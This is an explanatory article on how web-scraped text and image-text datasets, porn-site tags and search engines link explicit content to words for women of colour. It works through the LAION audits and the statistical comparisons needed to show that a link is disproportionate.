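# Sexualised and explicit content associated with women of colour in text and image-text datasets

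## How web-scraped datasets are built and what a disproportionate link means

Developers train language models and image generators on very large datasets, much of which they copy from the public web. A text dataset holds passages from web pages, and an image-text dataset holds images paired with the text that accompanied them on the page. Pornography is common on the web, so these datasets contain it too. Since 2021 researchers have looked in particular for explicit material that appears beside, or comes up in searches for, words for women of colour, such as "Latina" or "Desi" (a word for people and things of South Asian origin). Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, reported such material in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million image-text pairs.

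"Explicit content" means pornographic text or images, including depictions of sexual violence. Dataset builders often tag it "NSFW" ("not safe for work"). "Sexualised content" is broader and includes anything that presents a person mainly as a sexual object, whether or not it is pornographic. "Women of colour" are women whom others perceive or describe as not white. Studies differ in which groups they include, and a result for one group does not necessarily hold for another.

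### From a web page to a dataset

The datasets that auditors have studied most start, wholly or partly, from the web archive of Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 to give researchers and small companies a web archive like those that only the big search companies had. Common Crawl says its archive holds over 300 billion pages. Its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a release of 2.20 billion pages, which the crawler gathered in two weeks.

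Common Crawl covers only part of the web. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024) draws on interviews with the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer to explain how the crawler selects pages. It ranks each web domain by harmonic centrality, a score that rises with the number of other domains that link to it, with indirect links counting for less. High-scoring domains are more likely to enter a crawl, and the crawler takes more of their pages. Most of the content is in English. Facebook and the *New York Times* block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Apart from fighting spam, the staff do not curate the content, because they believe whoever uses the data should decide what to remove.

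In an invented example, a hospital's website shows a photograph of a nurse at a bedside. The image tag in the page's code contains the photograph's address and its alt text, "Latina nurse talking to a patient". Alt text is a description that a web page attaches to an image. Screen-reader software reads it aloud to blind and low-vision users, and search engines use it to index pictures without analysing them. Much of it is poor or absent. WebAIM (2025), a web accessibility organisation, checked the home pages of a million leading sites and found that 18.5% of the images had no alt text. Of the images that had some, 13.4% had text such as "image", "blank" or a file name, or text that only repeated its surroundings. The accessibility and search purposes can also conflict. As Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who's in and who's out?*, many sites write alt text to rise in search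 results rather than to describe the image faithfully. A racial word in alt text may therefore describe the person in the picture, or it may be a keyword chosen because people search for it.

Common Crawl archives the code of the hospital's page but usually not the photograph. The dataset builder carries out the next steps, which *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes for the largest dataset of LAION, a non-profit research organisation. LAION's software found every image tag with alt text, identified the likely language of the text, and downloaded the image from its original address. It discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, along with redundant and potentially malicious files. It then applied a CLIP filter, which used a model named CLIP to score how well each text matched its image and dropped every pair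 below a cut-off. This last step removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.

An image that passes the filters is recorded as a row in a table. The row holds the image's web address, alt text, dimensions, CLIP score and an automatic estimate of whether it is explicit, but not the image itself. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organisation discarded the images after scoring them, and anyone who wants to train on the dataset must download them again from the web. Because links stop working, two teams that audit the same dataset a year apart may not see exactly the same images.

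### How CLIP scores a pair

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP has two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Both networks place their embeddings in the same space, so a picture of a dog and the words "a dog" can end up close together.

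During training, the networks receive a batch of N matching image-text pairs. Training adjusts the networks to increase each image's similarity to its own text and decrease its similarity to the other texts in the batch. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives more than a billion wrong pairings per batch. The model learns what a word such as "nurse" means only from the images that tend to accompany it, so it also learns whatever habits web publishers have in labelling people.

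The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For an image embedding **u** and a text embedding **v**,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The cosine of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. CLIP first scales every embedding to length 1, so the sum of products equals the cosine (*Generative Models*, 2026).

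Scores for real pairs are far lower than 0.96. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) set the cut-off for LAION-400M at 0.3 after looking at examples. The score is used to rank pairs against each other, and a score of 0.3 does not mean that a caption is 30% accurate.

The score doesn't account for whether an image is explicit, so a pornographic image with accurate alt text counts as a good pair and may pass more easily than the image of the nurse with a clumsy caption. Removing explicit content requires a separate classifier. LAION's builders tagged such images in LAION-5B but left most of them in, so that each user could decide whether to exclude them.

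### The datasets

LAION-400M contains 413 million pairs. Schuhmann and colleagues released it in 2021 as an open counterpart to the unpublished dataset behind CLIP. Researchers have trained open versions of CLIP on it, and Google used a subset for its image generator Imagen. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. Stable Diffusion's developers trained the image generator on subsets of LAION-5B, and Hong and colleagues say Midjourney's makers also used LAION-type data. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 it reissued the collection as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs, in two versions, one of which leaves out most of the explicit images (LAION, 2024). *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still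 describes the LAION family as the most common data for open replications of CLIP.

CommonPool is even larger, with 12.8 billion pairs from crawls between 2014 and 2022. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *DataComp* as raw material for a competition in dataset filtering. They screened it with an explicit-content detector but left out the CLIP filter. They then trained CLIP models on many filtered versions of it, and the best model used DataComp-1B, a subset of 1.4 billion pairs.

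*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", a text dataset that Google researchers made for the language model T5. Its English version contains 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens (roughly, words), all from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). Google also trained its Switch Transformer on C4. EleutherAI, a research collective, built another text dataset, the Pile, and trained its GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX models on it. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, the largest of which is a filtered slice of Common Crawl. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a financial language model trained on both C4 and the Pile.

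The audits cover these datasets because they are the ones outsiders can open. Baack notes that leading companies increasingly disclose nothing about their training data. A finding about LAION-5B can be extended to a proprietary collection only by inference from similar methods, and that inference is weaker where a company crawls the web itself or filters more heavily.

### Presence, frequency and disproportion

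Three different claims are easily confused: that a dataset contains explicit content, that explicit content often appears beside a group's name, and that such content appears beside that group's name more often than beside a comparison group's.

Dataset builders themselves report explicit content in their data. Their detectors flagged under 1% of the images in LAION-400M and 3% of the 5.85 billion in LAION-5B, or about 175 million images. Gadre and colleagues removed around 19% of their downloads before releasing CommonPool. These percentages can't be used to rank the sources, because the CommonPool figure comes from before any CLIP filtering and includes pairs with obscene or threatening text.

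Frequency is the conditional probability P(explicit | term A), the share of explicit entries among all entries whose text contains term A. If that share is high, people who search the dataset for the term, or models trained on it, will often encounter the term alongside explicit content. That is a serious finding in its own right. The 2021 audit by Birhane and colleagues reported high rates for "Latina" and "Desi" but did not count a corresponding term for white women.

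To claim disproportion one needs the second rate too. The relative rate is

$$\text{relative rate} = \frac{P(\text{explicit}\mid\text{term A})}{P(\text{explicit}\mid\text{term B})}$$

A value of 1 means that explicit content appears at the same rate beside both terms, and a value above 1 means that it is more common beside term A. The table gives an example for a non-white group X, in which all the numbers are invented.

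| Whom the text names | Entries | Explicit entries | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women of group X | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| White women | 500,000 | 40,000 | 8% |
| Men of group X | 80,000 | 800 | 1% |
| White men | 500,000 | 5,000 | 1% |

The relative rate for women of group X against white women is 20% divided by 8%, or 2.5. Yet there are ten times as many explicit entries for white women, because the dataset mentions them so much more often. Somebody who only counted pornographic images would therefore conclude that the problem mainly concerns white women, the opposite of what they would conclude from comparing rates. If the rate for white women had been 25%, the relative rate would have been 0.8. The 20% alone is therefore not enough to tell whether explicit content is disproportionately linked to women of group X.

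The rate for the whole dataset is a poor substitute for term B. If that rate is 3%, then 20% looks like a nearly sevenfold excess, but a web dataset includes many pictures of furniture, logos and landscapes, so much of the excess might appear for any word that denotes a woman. A better term is hard to choose. Caption writers may often not mention that a woman is white, in which case "white woman" matches a small, unrepresentative selection of the pictures that show white women, while "woman" matches women of every race.

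The explicit share of entries for a term depends on how many ordinary entries the dataset contains as well as how many explicit ones. Baack argues that Common Crawl's reliance on links makes content from digitally marginalised communities less likely to enter the archive. If so, ordinary pictures of women in those communities may be missing, which would raise the explicit share even with no additional pornographic images. Detection errors also distort the relative rate between two terms if the detector misses a larger fraction of explicit entries for one term than for the other. If it misses the same fraction for both and raises no false alarms, the relative rate is unchanged because the fraction cancels.

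This kind of comparison can be done at scale. Dodge and colleagues made one in C4, on a different subject, by counting emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Of those words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". They used the same measure for both groups, so the two percentages can be meaningfully compared.

### Why race and gender belong together

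If the rows of the invented table are added up by race, people of group X have 4,800 explicit entries out of 100,000, or 4.8%, and white people have 45,000 out of a million, or 4.5%. A study that compared only races would find a relative rate of about 1.07 and might reasonably report no meaningful difference. Adding up the rows by gender shows a large gap, with a rate of 8.5% for all women and 1% for men, but white women supply 96% of the women's entries, so the women's average is close to the rate for white women alone. Neither summary shows the 20% rate for women of group X.

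Real data may not look like this, but only a study that crosses race with gender could show whether they do. Patterns that depend on a combination of traits do occur. Hong and colleagues found that CLIP filtering excluded data about older women and younger men at higher rates, which an average over all women, or over all older people, would obscure.

An average over all "women of colour" can also hide a high rate for one group, such as Black, Latina, East Asian or South Asian women, behind low rates for the rest. These groups overlap, since a Latina woman may also be white or Black. Audits usually record a word in a caption or a label that somebody assigned based on a woman's appearance. "Latina" is feminine, while "Desi" applies equally to men, food and clothes, so a fair comparison term for one would be a poor comparison term for the other.

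## Racial labels on pornography sites and in search engines

Pornography sites sort videos by labels that uploaders choose, and some of these labels name a nationality, skin colour or religion. Such labels were in use long before LAION-400M, and they are a likely source of the explicit material that auditors later found beside racial words in datasets.

### How uploaders label videos

In *Deep tags*, Mazières, Trachman and colleagues (2014) collected the labels of 786,121 videos from xHamster and 1,166,278 from XNXX, then the two most popular pornographic video platforms. xHamster made uploaders choose from a fixed list of categories. XNXX let them invent their own tags and had accumulated more than 70,000, although the most popular 5% covered over 90% of the videos. To find which tags were associated, the researchers compared the number of videos carrying each pair of tags with the number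 expected by chance, because otherwise the most common tags would have seemed linked to everything.

Mazières and colleagues explain that uploaders choose tags by guessing what viewers will search for. A tag is therefore partly a description and partly an advertisement, much like the alt text that Hong and colleagues found on ordinary sites seeking a better search ranking. Most uploaders are pseudonymous users who did not produce the videos. According to *Flattening Fantasies* (Chandio, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), they often repost existing videos with new titles and tags based on what they think will sell. The same footage can thus acquire several ethnic labels that the woman in it did not choose.

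### The language of 5.4 million titles

Chandio and colleagues collected the public records of 5,412,529 xHamster videos in July 2024. Of the site's 981 categories, 182 name a nationality. About two-thirds of the videos (3,547,673) had no nationality tag, and 1,841,860 had exactly one. The researchers dropped the roughly 23,000 videos with more than one, because some uploaders add irrelevant tags to attract viewers. "American" was the most common nationality, with 450,865 videos, followed by "German" with 215,989 and "Japanese" with 146,914. The researchers then studied the 71 nationalities with at least 1,000 videos, treating the untagged videos as a separate nationality.

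For each nationality they joined all the titles into one long document and gave every word a TF-IDF score, a standard measure of how characteristic a word is of a document. For a group *c* and a word *w*,

$$\text{TF-IDF}(c,w)=\text{TF}(w\mid c)\cdot\text{IDF}(w)$$

TF, the term frequency, is how often the word occurs in the group's titles. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is higher when fewer groups use the word. Its simplest form is the logarithm of the number of groups divided by the number of groups that use the word.

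Suppose "maid" makes up 3 in every 1,000 words of the French titles but never occurs in the titles of the other three groups. Its score for "French" is 0.003 × ln(4/1), or about 0.004. "Sex" might make up 40 in every 1,000 words, but if all four groups use it, its score is 0.040 × ln(4/4), which is zero. (Many programs add a constant so that words used by every group keep some weight.) A high score means that a word sets a group apart, not that most of the group's titles contain it.

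Each nationality then has a list of scores, one per word, and two lists can be compared by their cosine similarity, as with CLIP's embeddings. Chandio and colleagues grouped the lists using Ward's method, which starts with each nationality in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add least to the variation within clusters when combined. This produced eight broad clusters. Indian titles clustered with Pakistani and Bangladeshi ones, Spanish titles with Mexican and Argentine ones, and Nigerian titles with American, Australian and Canadian ones.

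Geography explains some of this, but language probably explains much more. Many Asian and Middle Eastern titles use local words for sexual acts, so they would differ from English titles even if they described identical scenes. The researchers also removed only English function words such as "the", so German or Spanish ones would have remained and made those titles look more distinctive than their content was.

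The same problem affects Chandio and colleagues' measure of what is normal in pornography. They drew random sets of titles from the whole collection and calculated how closely each nationality's titles resembled them. Every group differed from the random sets by more than chance would explain. Untagged titles came closest, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, followed by American titles at 0.93. Untagged titles make up about two-thirds of a random set, so their high score is almost guaranteed. Chandio and colleagues argue that size cannot account for the American score, because German titles make up 4% of the collection and scored only 0.53, while Canadian titles make up 0.3% and scored 0.80. That is a fair argument about size, but Canadian titles may score high mainly because they are in English.

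The findings for particular groups are easier to interpret:

- **Saudi and French.** "Hijab" and "Muslim" were among the 20 most characteristic words of Saudi-tagged titles. A French slang word for women of North African descent appeared under both tags, which Chandio and colleagues trace to the sexualisation of Maghrebi women under French colonial rule. They also point to titles that call a well-known performer Muslim, apparently because of her looks, although she is from a Christian background.
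- **Indian and Indonesian.** Indian titles often used words for a sister-in-law or a maid, and Indonesian ones a word for a mother-in-law. The researchers read these as domestic taboos within a culture rather than an outsider's fantasy, and compare them with "mom" in American titles.
- **Mexican.** A derogatory use of the Spanish word for a prostitute was characteristic here, as an Arabic equivalent was of Saudi titles.
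- **Japanese.** Women tended to appear in service jobs, such as nurse or saleswoman, and men as cheating husbands or as people abusing a position of trust.
- **Colombian and Nigerian.** Most of the characteristic words were generic sexual terms in English, and very few referred to the country or region.

For gender, the researchers used Word2Vec, a method that gives each word an embedding based on the words around it. They averaged the embeddings of masculine words such as "he" and "man", did the same for feminine words, and computed for any other word

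$$G(w)=\frac{d(w,m)}{d(w,f)+d(w,m)}$$

where *d* is the cosine distance to the masculine average *m* or the feminine average *f*. A score above 0.5 means that the word lies closer to the feminine side. In untagged titles "stud" scored 0.28 and "chick" 0.70. American and untagged titles described women mostly by their appearance and men often by manual jobs, so women whose nationality nobody mentioned were sexualised too. The ethnic labels changed the form this took. Whether they increased its amount is a question this design can't settle, because every title in the collection advertises pornography.

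### The unmarked norm

Most videos have no nationality tag, and the most common tags are "American" and then "German", so the counts don't support the conclusion that pornography is mostly about foreign or non-white women. Chandio and colleagues interpret a missing tag to mean that the uploader treated the performer's origin as the default, so a tag marks a departure from an unstated norm. If race works the same way, uploaders will name it far more often for Latina or Asian women than for white women.

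This could make a search for a racial word return a lot of explicit material even when the group is a small minority of the women shown. All numbers in the following example are invented.

| | Latina women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit images | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Ordinary images | 9,000 | 63,000 |
| Explicit images whose text names the group | 800 (80%) | 350 (5%) |
| Ordinary images whose text names the group | 900 (10%) | 3,150 (5%) |
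| Explicit share of entries that name the group | 47% | 10% |

White women appear in seven times as many explicit images, and exactly a tenth of each group's images are explicit. Yet a search for the group's name returns 47% explicit entries for Latina women and 10% for white women, a relative rate of 4.7. The whole difference comes from labelling. If *E* and *O* are the numbers of explicit and ordinary images of a group, and *p* and *q* the shares of each that name the group, then

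$$P(\text{explicit}\mid\text{name})=\frac{pE}{pE+qO}$$

The explicit share is inflated because pornographers name the group more often than everybody else does (*p* is larger than *q*). A lack of racial labels on white women's pornography would not be enough to inflate it. In the example, if ordinary captions also named Latina women 80% of the time, the explicit share would fall back to 10%.

The association would still affect a model trained on such entries, because almost half of its examples would pair the word "Latina" with an explicit image.

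The xHamster data only partly support the explanation. They concern nationality, and the site has separate racial categories such as "Latino", so a video without a nationality tag may still have a racial one. American performers may be of any race. Chandio and colleagues did not count who appears in the videos, and their figures cannot be used to calculate *p* for white women. It is plausible that uploaders seldom label white women by race, but this remains an assumption.

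### Noble's searches for "black girls"

Search results brought the link between racial labels and pornography to public attention well before the dataset audits. Safiya Noble, an information scholar at UCLA, first searched Google for "black girls" in 2009, at a friend's suggestion. The first page of results was full of pornography, although she had typed no sexual words. She kept searching until 2016, as she recounts in an extract from her book *Algorithms of Oppression*, published by Time in 2018.

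*Missed Connections* (Noble, 2012), an article for the feminist magazine *Bitch* reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes how Noble asked university students to imagine a girl of 8 or 16 looking herself up. The students saw a pornographic site at the top of the results, assumed they had made a mistake, and tried again with quotation marks or checked that nobody was logged in. Searches for "Latinas" and "Asian women" led to pornography, dating and fetishisation. "Black women" led instead to pages about anger and unattractiveness, so changing "girls" to "women" replaced one stereotype with another. Pornography sites often call adult women "girls", which may be why the search using that word had the worst results.

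Noble argues that a high rank is not a neutral record of what people want, because companies with money can optimise their pages and buy advertising against a group's name, while members of the group have little say. She connects the results to images of Black women as sexually available that are as old as the United States. Her searches show what Google returned, but not how much money, clicks or the supply of pages contributed. She did observe that the nonprofit Black Girls Rock! rose on the first page while it was promoting a television special, which suggests that traffic mattered.

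The comparison with white women is less clear. The Markup (2020), an American news organisation that investigates technology, reports that Noble's students got milder results for "White girls". But in the extract in Time, Noble includes white girls among the groups whose 2013 results were commercialised, sexualised or treated as curiosities. She gives no count for either group in these accounts, so they can't be used to compare rates.

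Google changed the results without an official announcement. On 15 April 2012 Noble wrote that pornography was no longer the main result for "Black girls". In her book, she dates a change to about five months after the article but does not claim that the article caused it.

### Google's advertising tool and other searches

Eight years later, the association was still present elsewhere in Google's products. The Markup tested the Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms to advertisers, by entering "Black", "Latina", "Asian" and "White" with "girls" and the corresponding terms with "boys". "Black girls" produced 435 suggestions. Google's filter classed 203 of them (47%) as "adult ideas", and many of the other 232 also led to pornography. Most suggestions for Latina and Asian girls and for Black, Latino and Asian boys were also pornographic. "White girls" and "White boys" produced no suggestions.

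The test found very unequal treatment of the groups, but it gives no rate for white girls because there were no suggestions to count. Google did not explain why there were none. If someone had already blocked the white terms, the result would show that Google protected one group and neglected the others, but not how the underlying web pages differ. After The Markup's inquiry, Google removed the suggestions, apparently by blocking every combination of a race or ethnicity with "boys" or "girls". A spokesperson called the language offensive and said that the filters had not worked as intended.

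People interviewed by The Markup disagreed about the cause. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, said Google was reflecting the web, where pornography companies had produced more material for the phrase than publishers serving young Black women had. On her account, *O* in the formula above was too small. Google's spokesperson agreed that its products can pick up biases from web data. Noble replied that many Black communities were already online and that search engines failed to show them in results.

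Urman and Makhortykh (2022), in *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, supplied some of the missing comparisons with a broader audit. They combined 242 national, ethnic, regional and religious terms with seven words such as "women", "men" and "girls", and ran the resulting 1,694 queries on Google on nine days in July and August 2020, from servers in Washington and Dublin. More than 80% of the queries that regularly attracted advertisements were about women, and over 90% of the advertisements led to dating or "mail-order bride" sites, content that is sexualised but seldom explicit.

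In the American sample, "Ukrainian females" drew the most advertisements, 6.8 on average, followed by "Russian females" with 5.2. "Asian females" and "Caribbean females" each drew 4.5. The pattern includes white women as well as women of colour, and Urman and Makhortykh describe it as sexualising women from the Global South and East. Query popularity did not explain the pattern, because most of the queries with many advertisements were less popular than randomly chosen queries with none.

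The unpaid results were more mixed. "Peruvian", "Ukrainian" and "Moroccan" had the largest number of strong associations with sexualised words in the American sample, while "Luxembourger" and "Dutch" had the most in the Irish one. "Black" had comparatively few. Urman and Makhortykh trained their word embeddings on a small body of text, so a result such as "Luxembourger" may be little more than noise. They also found that the sexualised results Noble had reported for "Black girls" no longer appeared on the first page, and concluded that Google could make the same change for other groups.

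Google has since reduced explicit results for some of these searches. Reuters' *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'* (2022) reports Google's own figure for the reduction over one year, across searches related to ethnicity, gender and sexual preference. The figure does not include the starting level or a rate for white women. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Algorithm Tweaked To Show Less Porn* (2019) describes an earlier change for "lesbian", an identity word unrelated to race. Google's *Automated systems built for protection* states that its ranking limits explicit results for queries that do not seek them, even when the user has turned SafeSearch off.

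These changes affect the order in which Google shows pages but leave the pages themselves unchanged, so they do not help dataset builders who work from Common Crawl's archive.

### From a title to alt text

Video platforms usually represent each video with a still image and a title. If the site's software also copies the title or tags into the image's alt text, the still can enter a dataset in the same way as the photograph of the nurse, and a title that fits the picture would help it pass the CLIP filter. The training caption would then be text the uploader chose by guessing what viewers search for.

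Mazières and colleagues document that uploaders choose tags with searches in mind, and LAION's builders describe how they paired images with alt text. The link between these steps is inferred, because no study has followed a title from a pornography site into a dataset. Chandio and colleagues leave the spread of this language beyond pornography to later research. Platforms may write alt text differently from titles, block crawlers or remove images before anyone downloads them. Explicit captions may also come from photo galleries, advertisements or dating sites, whose labelling habits these studies did not measure. To find out how much each source contributes, researchers would have to compare the alt text in a dataset with the titles and tags on the pages the images came from.

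## Searches and word counts in LAION-400M

When LAION released LAION-400M in August 2021, it also opened a public search page so that anyone could see the dataset's contents. Users soon complained that innocent words regularly brought up pornographic and violent images. Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe took up these complaints in September. Their audit consists of searches on LAION's page and a count of words in the captions, and the count is much stronger evidence than the searches.

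### The searches

Birhane and colleagues used the version of the page that was online on 12 September 2021. They typed words with no sexual meaning, mostly one at a time, and published screens of the results after blurring them by hand. The queries included:

- **Nationality and region:** "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian"
- **Kinship:** "Aunty" and "Mummy", as well as "Maa" (mother in Hindi and several other languages) and "Abuela" (grandmother in Spanish)
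- **Demographic terms:** "Latina", "Black woman"
- **Size:** "big", "small"

All of these searches brought up images that clearly came from pornographic websites. Some showed rape scenes, and others were doctored pictures of famous women. *Crawl the Web, Absorb the Bias*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that a search for "Korean" brought up explicit images of women.

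For "Black woman" and each of the other searches, the audit shows one blurred screen of results and gives no count of explicit images. Birhane and colleagues report a high ratio of explicit results but do not give the ratio for any query. They also describe nausea and headaches from sorting through the material, which may be one reason they published examples rather than a count.

The searches show that the images were in the dataset and that people with no interest in pornography would come across them, as Noble's students did on Google. They are weak evidence about race, because "big" and "small" also returned pornography, and Birhane and colleagues say that the slightest link to womanhood was enough. The researchers do not report a search for "white woman". They also searched for "African", "European", "CEO" and "terrorist", but they were looking for other stereotypes and do not report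 what share of the "African" or "European" results was explicit.

### Was the search engine at fault?

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the results could have come from the search software rather than the dataset. The software used CLIP to turn the typed word into an embedding, then displayed the images whose embeddings lay closest to it, regardless of whether their captions contained the word. The closest few of 413 million images can be quite unlike the rest. If, hypothetically, the dataset held 100,000 pictures of Latina women, 1,000 of them explicit, and CLIP placed the explicit ones slightly nearer to the word "Latina", the first screens would show only pornography, even though 99% of the pictures were ordinary.

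CLIP might well behave like this, because it also learned language from the web. In an appendix, Birhane and colleagues examine one unit in a CLIP network that responds most strongly to explicit images and sexual phrases. They take it as a sign that OpenAI's unpublished training data contained pornography. LAION used a different version of CLIP as its filter, so this finding makes it plausible that the filter behaves this way but does not confirm it.

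To test the dataset itself, without CLIP, the auditors downloaded the 32 files that list every entry's caption and web address. They picked out the entries whose captions contained "Desi", "Latina" or "Nun", three words that had repeatedly brought up pornography. They counted any of these entries as explicit if its caption or address contained at least one of seven strings of letters, including "porn", "sex", "adult", "hot" and "rape".

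| Word in caption | Entries | Entries with a listed string | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 16.4% |

This string match covers every entry that contains the word and ranks nothing, so a biased search engine cannot explain the percentages.

These figures can be consistent with what LAION had announced. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, put the explicit share of the whole dataset at less than 1% and considered that too low to be an issue. The 25,201 matched entries in the table make up 0.006% of LAION-400M, so they hardly affect the overall rate. Schuhmann's team had checked 3,456 entries by hand. A random sample of that size would contain only 0.3 "Desi" entries on average, so even a careful check of this kind provides almost no information about uncommon words.

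### The dataset's own flag

Each entry in LAION-400M also has an automatic estimate of whether the image is explicit. According to Schuhmann, CLIP compared the image with the names of ordinary categories, such as "selfie" and "landscape", and sexual ones. The software marked the entry "NSFW" if the two closest categories were both sexual, "UNSURE" if only one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was. Birhane and colleagues looked up these marks for the entries that matched their word list.

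| Word in caption | NSFW | UNSURE | UNLIKELY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 164 (1%) | 2,291 (19%) | 9,327 (79%) |
| Latina | 918 (9%) | 5,724 (54%) | 4,013 (38%) |
| Nun | 273 (10%) | 863 (31%) | 1,623 (59%) |

Only 164 of the 11,782 "Desi" entries were flagged "NSFW", so removing flagged entries would have left the other 11,618 in the dataset. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the flag is unreliable. Schuhmann's hand check supports this, since the flag had caught just 4 of the 12 explicit images in the sample.

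The flag is based on the picture, while the word list is checked against the text and address. They disagree far more often for "Desi" than for "Latina", for at least three possible reasons. Many of the "Desi" matches may be ordinary pictures with an innocent use of a listed word. Pornography sites may have illustrated their "Desi" pages with stills that show nothing explicit. Or CLIP may be worse at recognising explicit pictures of South Asian women. The auditors found a class of harmless images with sexual captions, which would fit either of the first two explanations. Somebody would have to look at the pictures to tell which method is wrong. A random sample of 400 of the 11,782 would be enough to estimate the explicit share to within about five percentage points.

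The published figures allow a stricter count of only the entries that both methods caught, if "UNSURE" is treated as caught. The rate is then 17.6% for "Latina", 7.1% for "Desi" and 6.8% for "Nun". "Desi" falls from first place to roughly level with "Nun", while "Latina" stays well above both. These are not the true rates either, because the flag produces many false positives and LAION had already deleted flagged entries whose text contained words related to children or teenagers. But the high rate for "Latina" evidently depends less on the choice of method than the high rate for "Desi" does.

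### Errors of string matching

A string search that is not limited to whole words will find "hot" in "photo", "hotel" and "screenshot", "sex" in "Sussex", and "rape" in "grape". The problem is worse in web addresses, which the auditors also searched, because websites often keep their pictures in a folder called "photos". If the auditors counted matches inside longer words, an unknown number of the matches are ordinary photographs from such folders.

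It is unclear from the audit whether a term had to appear as a whole word to be counted. The audit describes the check only as whether the terms "existed" in either field. It links to code for a separate experiment on which captions pass CLIP's cut-off, but not to code for this count.

The auditors probably searched for "Desi" as a separate word. A search for those four letters would also have found "design" and "designer". The 34,516 entries amount to one in 12,000, and "design" must be far more common than that in a dataset full of product pictures. That doesn't mean the auditors treated the sexual terms in the same way, particularly in addresses, where there are no spaces between words.

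Matching whole words instead of strings would remove only some of the errors. "Desi" often describes food, and a recipe picture captioned "hot desi chicken curry" would count as explicit under either rule. The list also misses explicit entries that contain none of its seven strings. Chandio and colleagues found that many Asian titles on xHamster use local words for sexual acts, and an English list would miss captions copied from those titles. The true rate for "Desi" could therefore be higher or lower than 34.1%.

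How much this matters for a comparison depends on the false alarms. Let *D* be the true explicit share of the entries for a word, *s* the share of explicit entries that the list catches, and *f* the share of ordinary entries that it catches by mistake. Then

$$\text{observed rate} = sD + f(1-D), \qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{\text{observed rate}-f}{s-f}$$

The list flags "Desi" entries as explicit 2.1 times as often as "Nun" entries. If it catches 80% of explicit entries and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones for both words, the true explicit shares would be 34% for "Desi" and 9% for "Nun", a ratio of 3.8. False alarms that affect both words equally therefore make the relative gap look smaller than it is.

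Unequal false-alarm rates can create a gap between the two words. If string matching still caught 80% of explicit entries, but also wrongly flagged 25% of ordinary "Desi" entries (such as those about curries) and 5% of ordinary "Nun" entries, the true explicit shares would be about 17% and 15%, which hardly differ. These error rates are invented. The real ones are unknown because the auditors did not check a sample of matches by hand. They also say that the task needs much more sophisticated techniques than string matching.

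The count is also of entries, so it can include the same picture more than once. LAION treated entries as duplicates only if both the address and the text were the same, so a still with the same caption on ten websites counts ten times. This makes the totals a poor guide to how many explicit pictures exist. It matters less for a study of training data, because a model trained on the dataset would also process the still ten times.

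### The missing comparison groups

Two of the three words are ethnic and the third, "Nun", is religious. Birhane and colleagues noticed that "Nun" often appears in the captions of explicit images, as do "mom" and "sister". It would therefore make an odd comparison group, and they do not present it as one. The relative rate of "Latina" to "Nun", 1.7, compares two pornographic themes.

The table does not include any word for white women, or even "woman", so the audit cannot show whether explicit material accompanies "Latina" or "Desi" disproportionately.

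Black women are also missing from the word counts, although the search for "Black woman" had returned pornography. Later in the paper, Birhane and colleagues write that the data "overwhelmingly sexualize Black women" and fetishise Asian women. Their own evidence about Black women in LAION-400M is the single screen of search results. The claim may be true, but the audit contains no figure to support "overwhelmingly".

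Filling these gaps would take little work, because the captions and addresses take up about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, and the same program could count more words. The most useful additions would be "woman", "white woman" and "Black woman", along with a nationality such as "Ukrainian" that mostly denotes white women but that advertisers and uploaders also sexualise. It would also help to add a word such as "chair". Hardly any "chair" entries should be explicit, so the share that the list flags would give a rough idea of how many false alarms it produces.

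Access is a greater obstacle. When LAION withdrew LAION-5B, it said it was temporarily taking down LAION-400M too, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Anyone repeating the count while the dataset is offline needs an older copy, though the Washington Post has since made its own count for "Latina".

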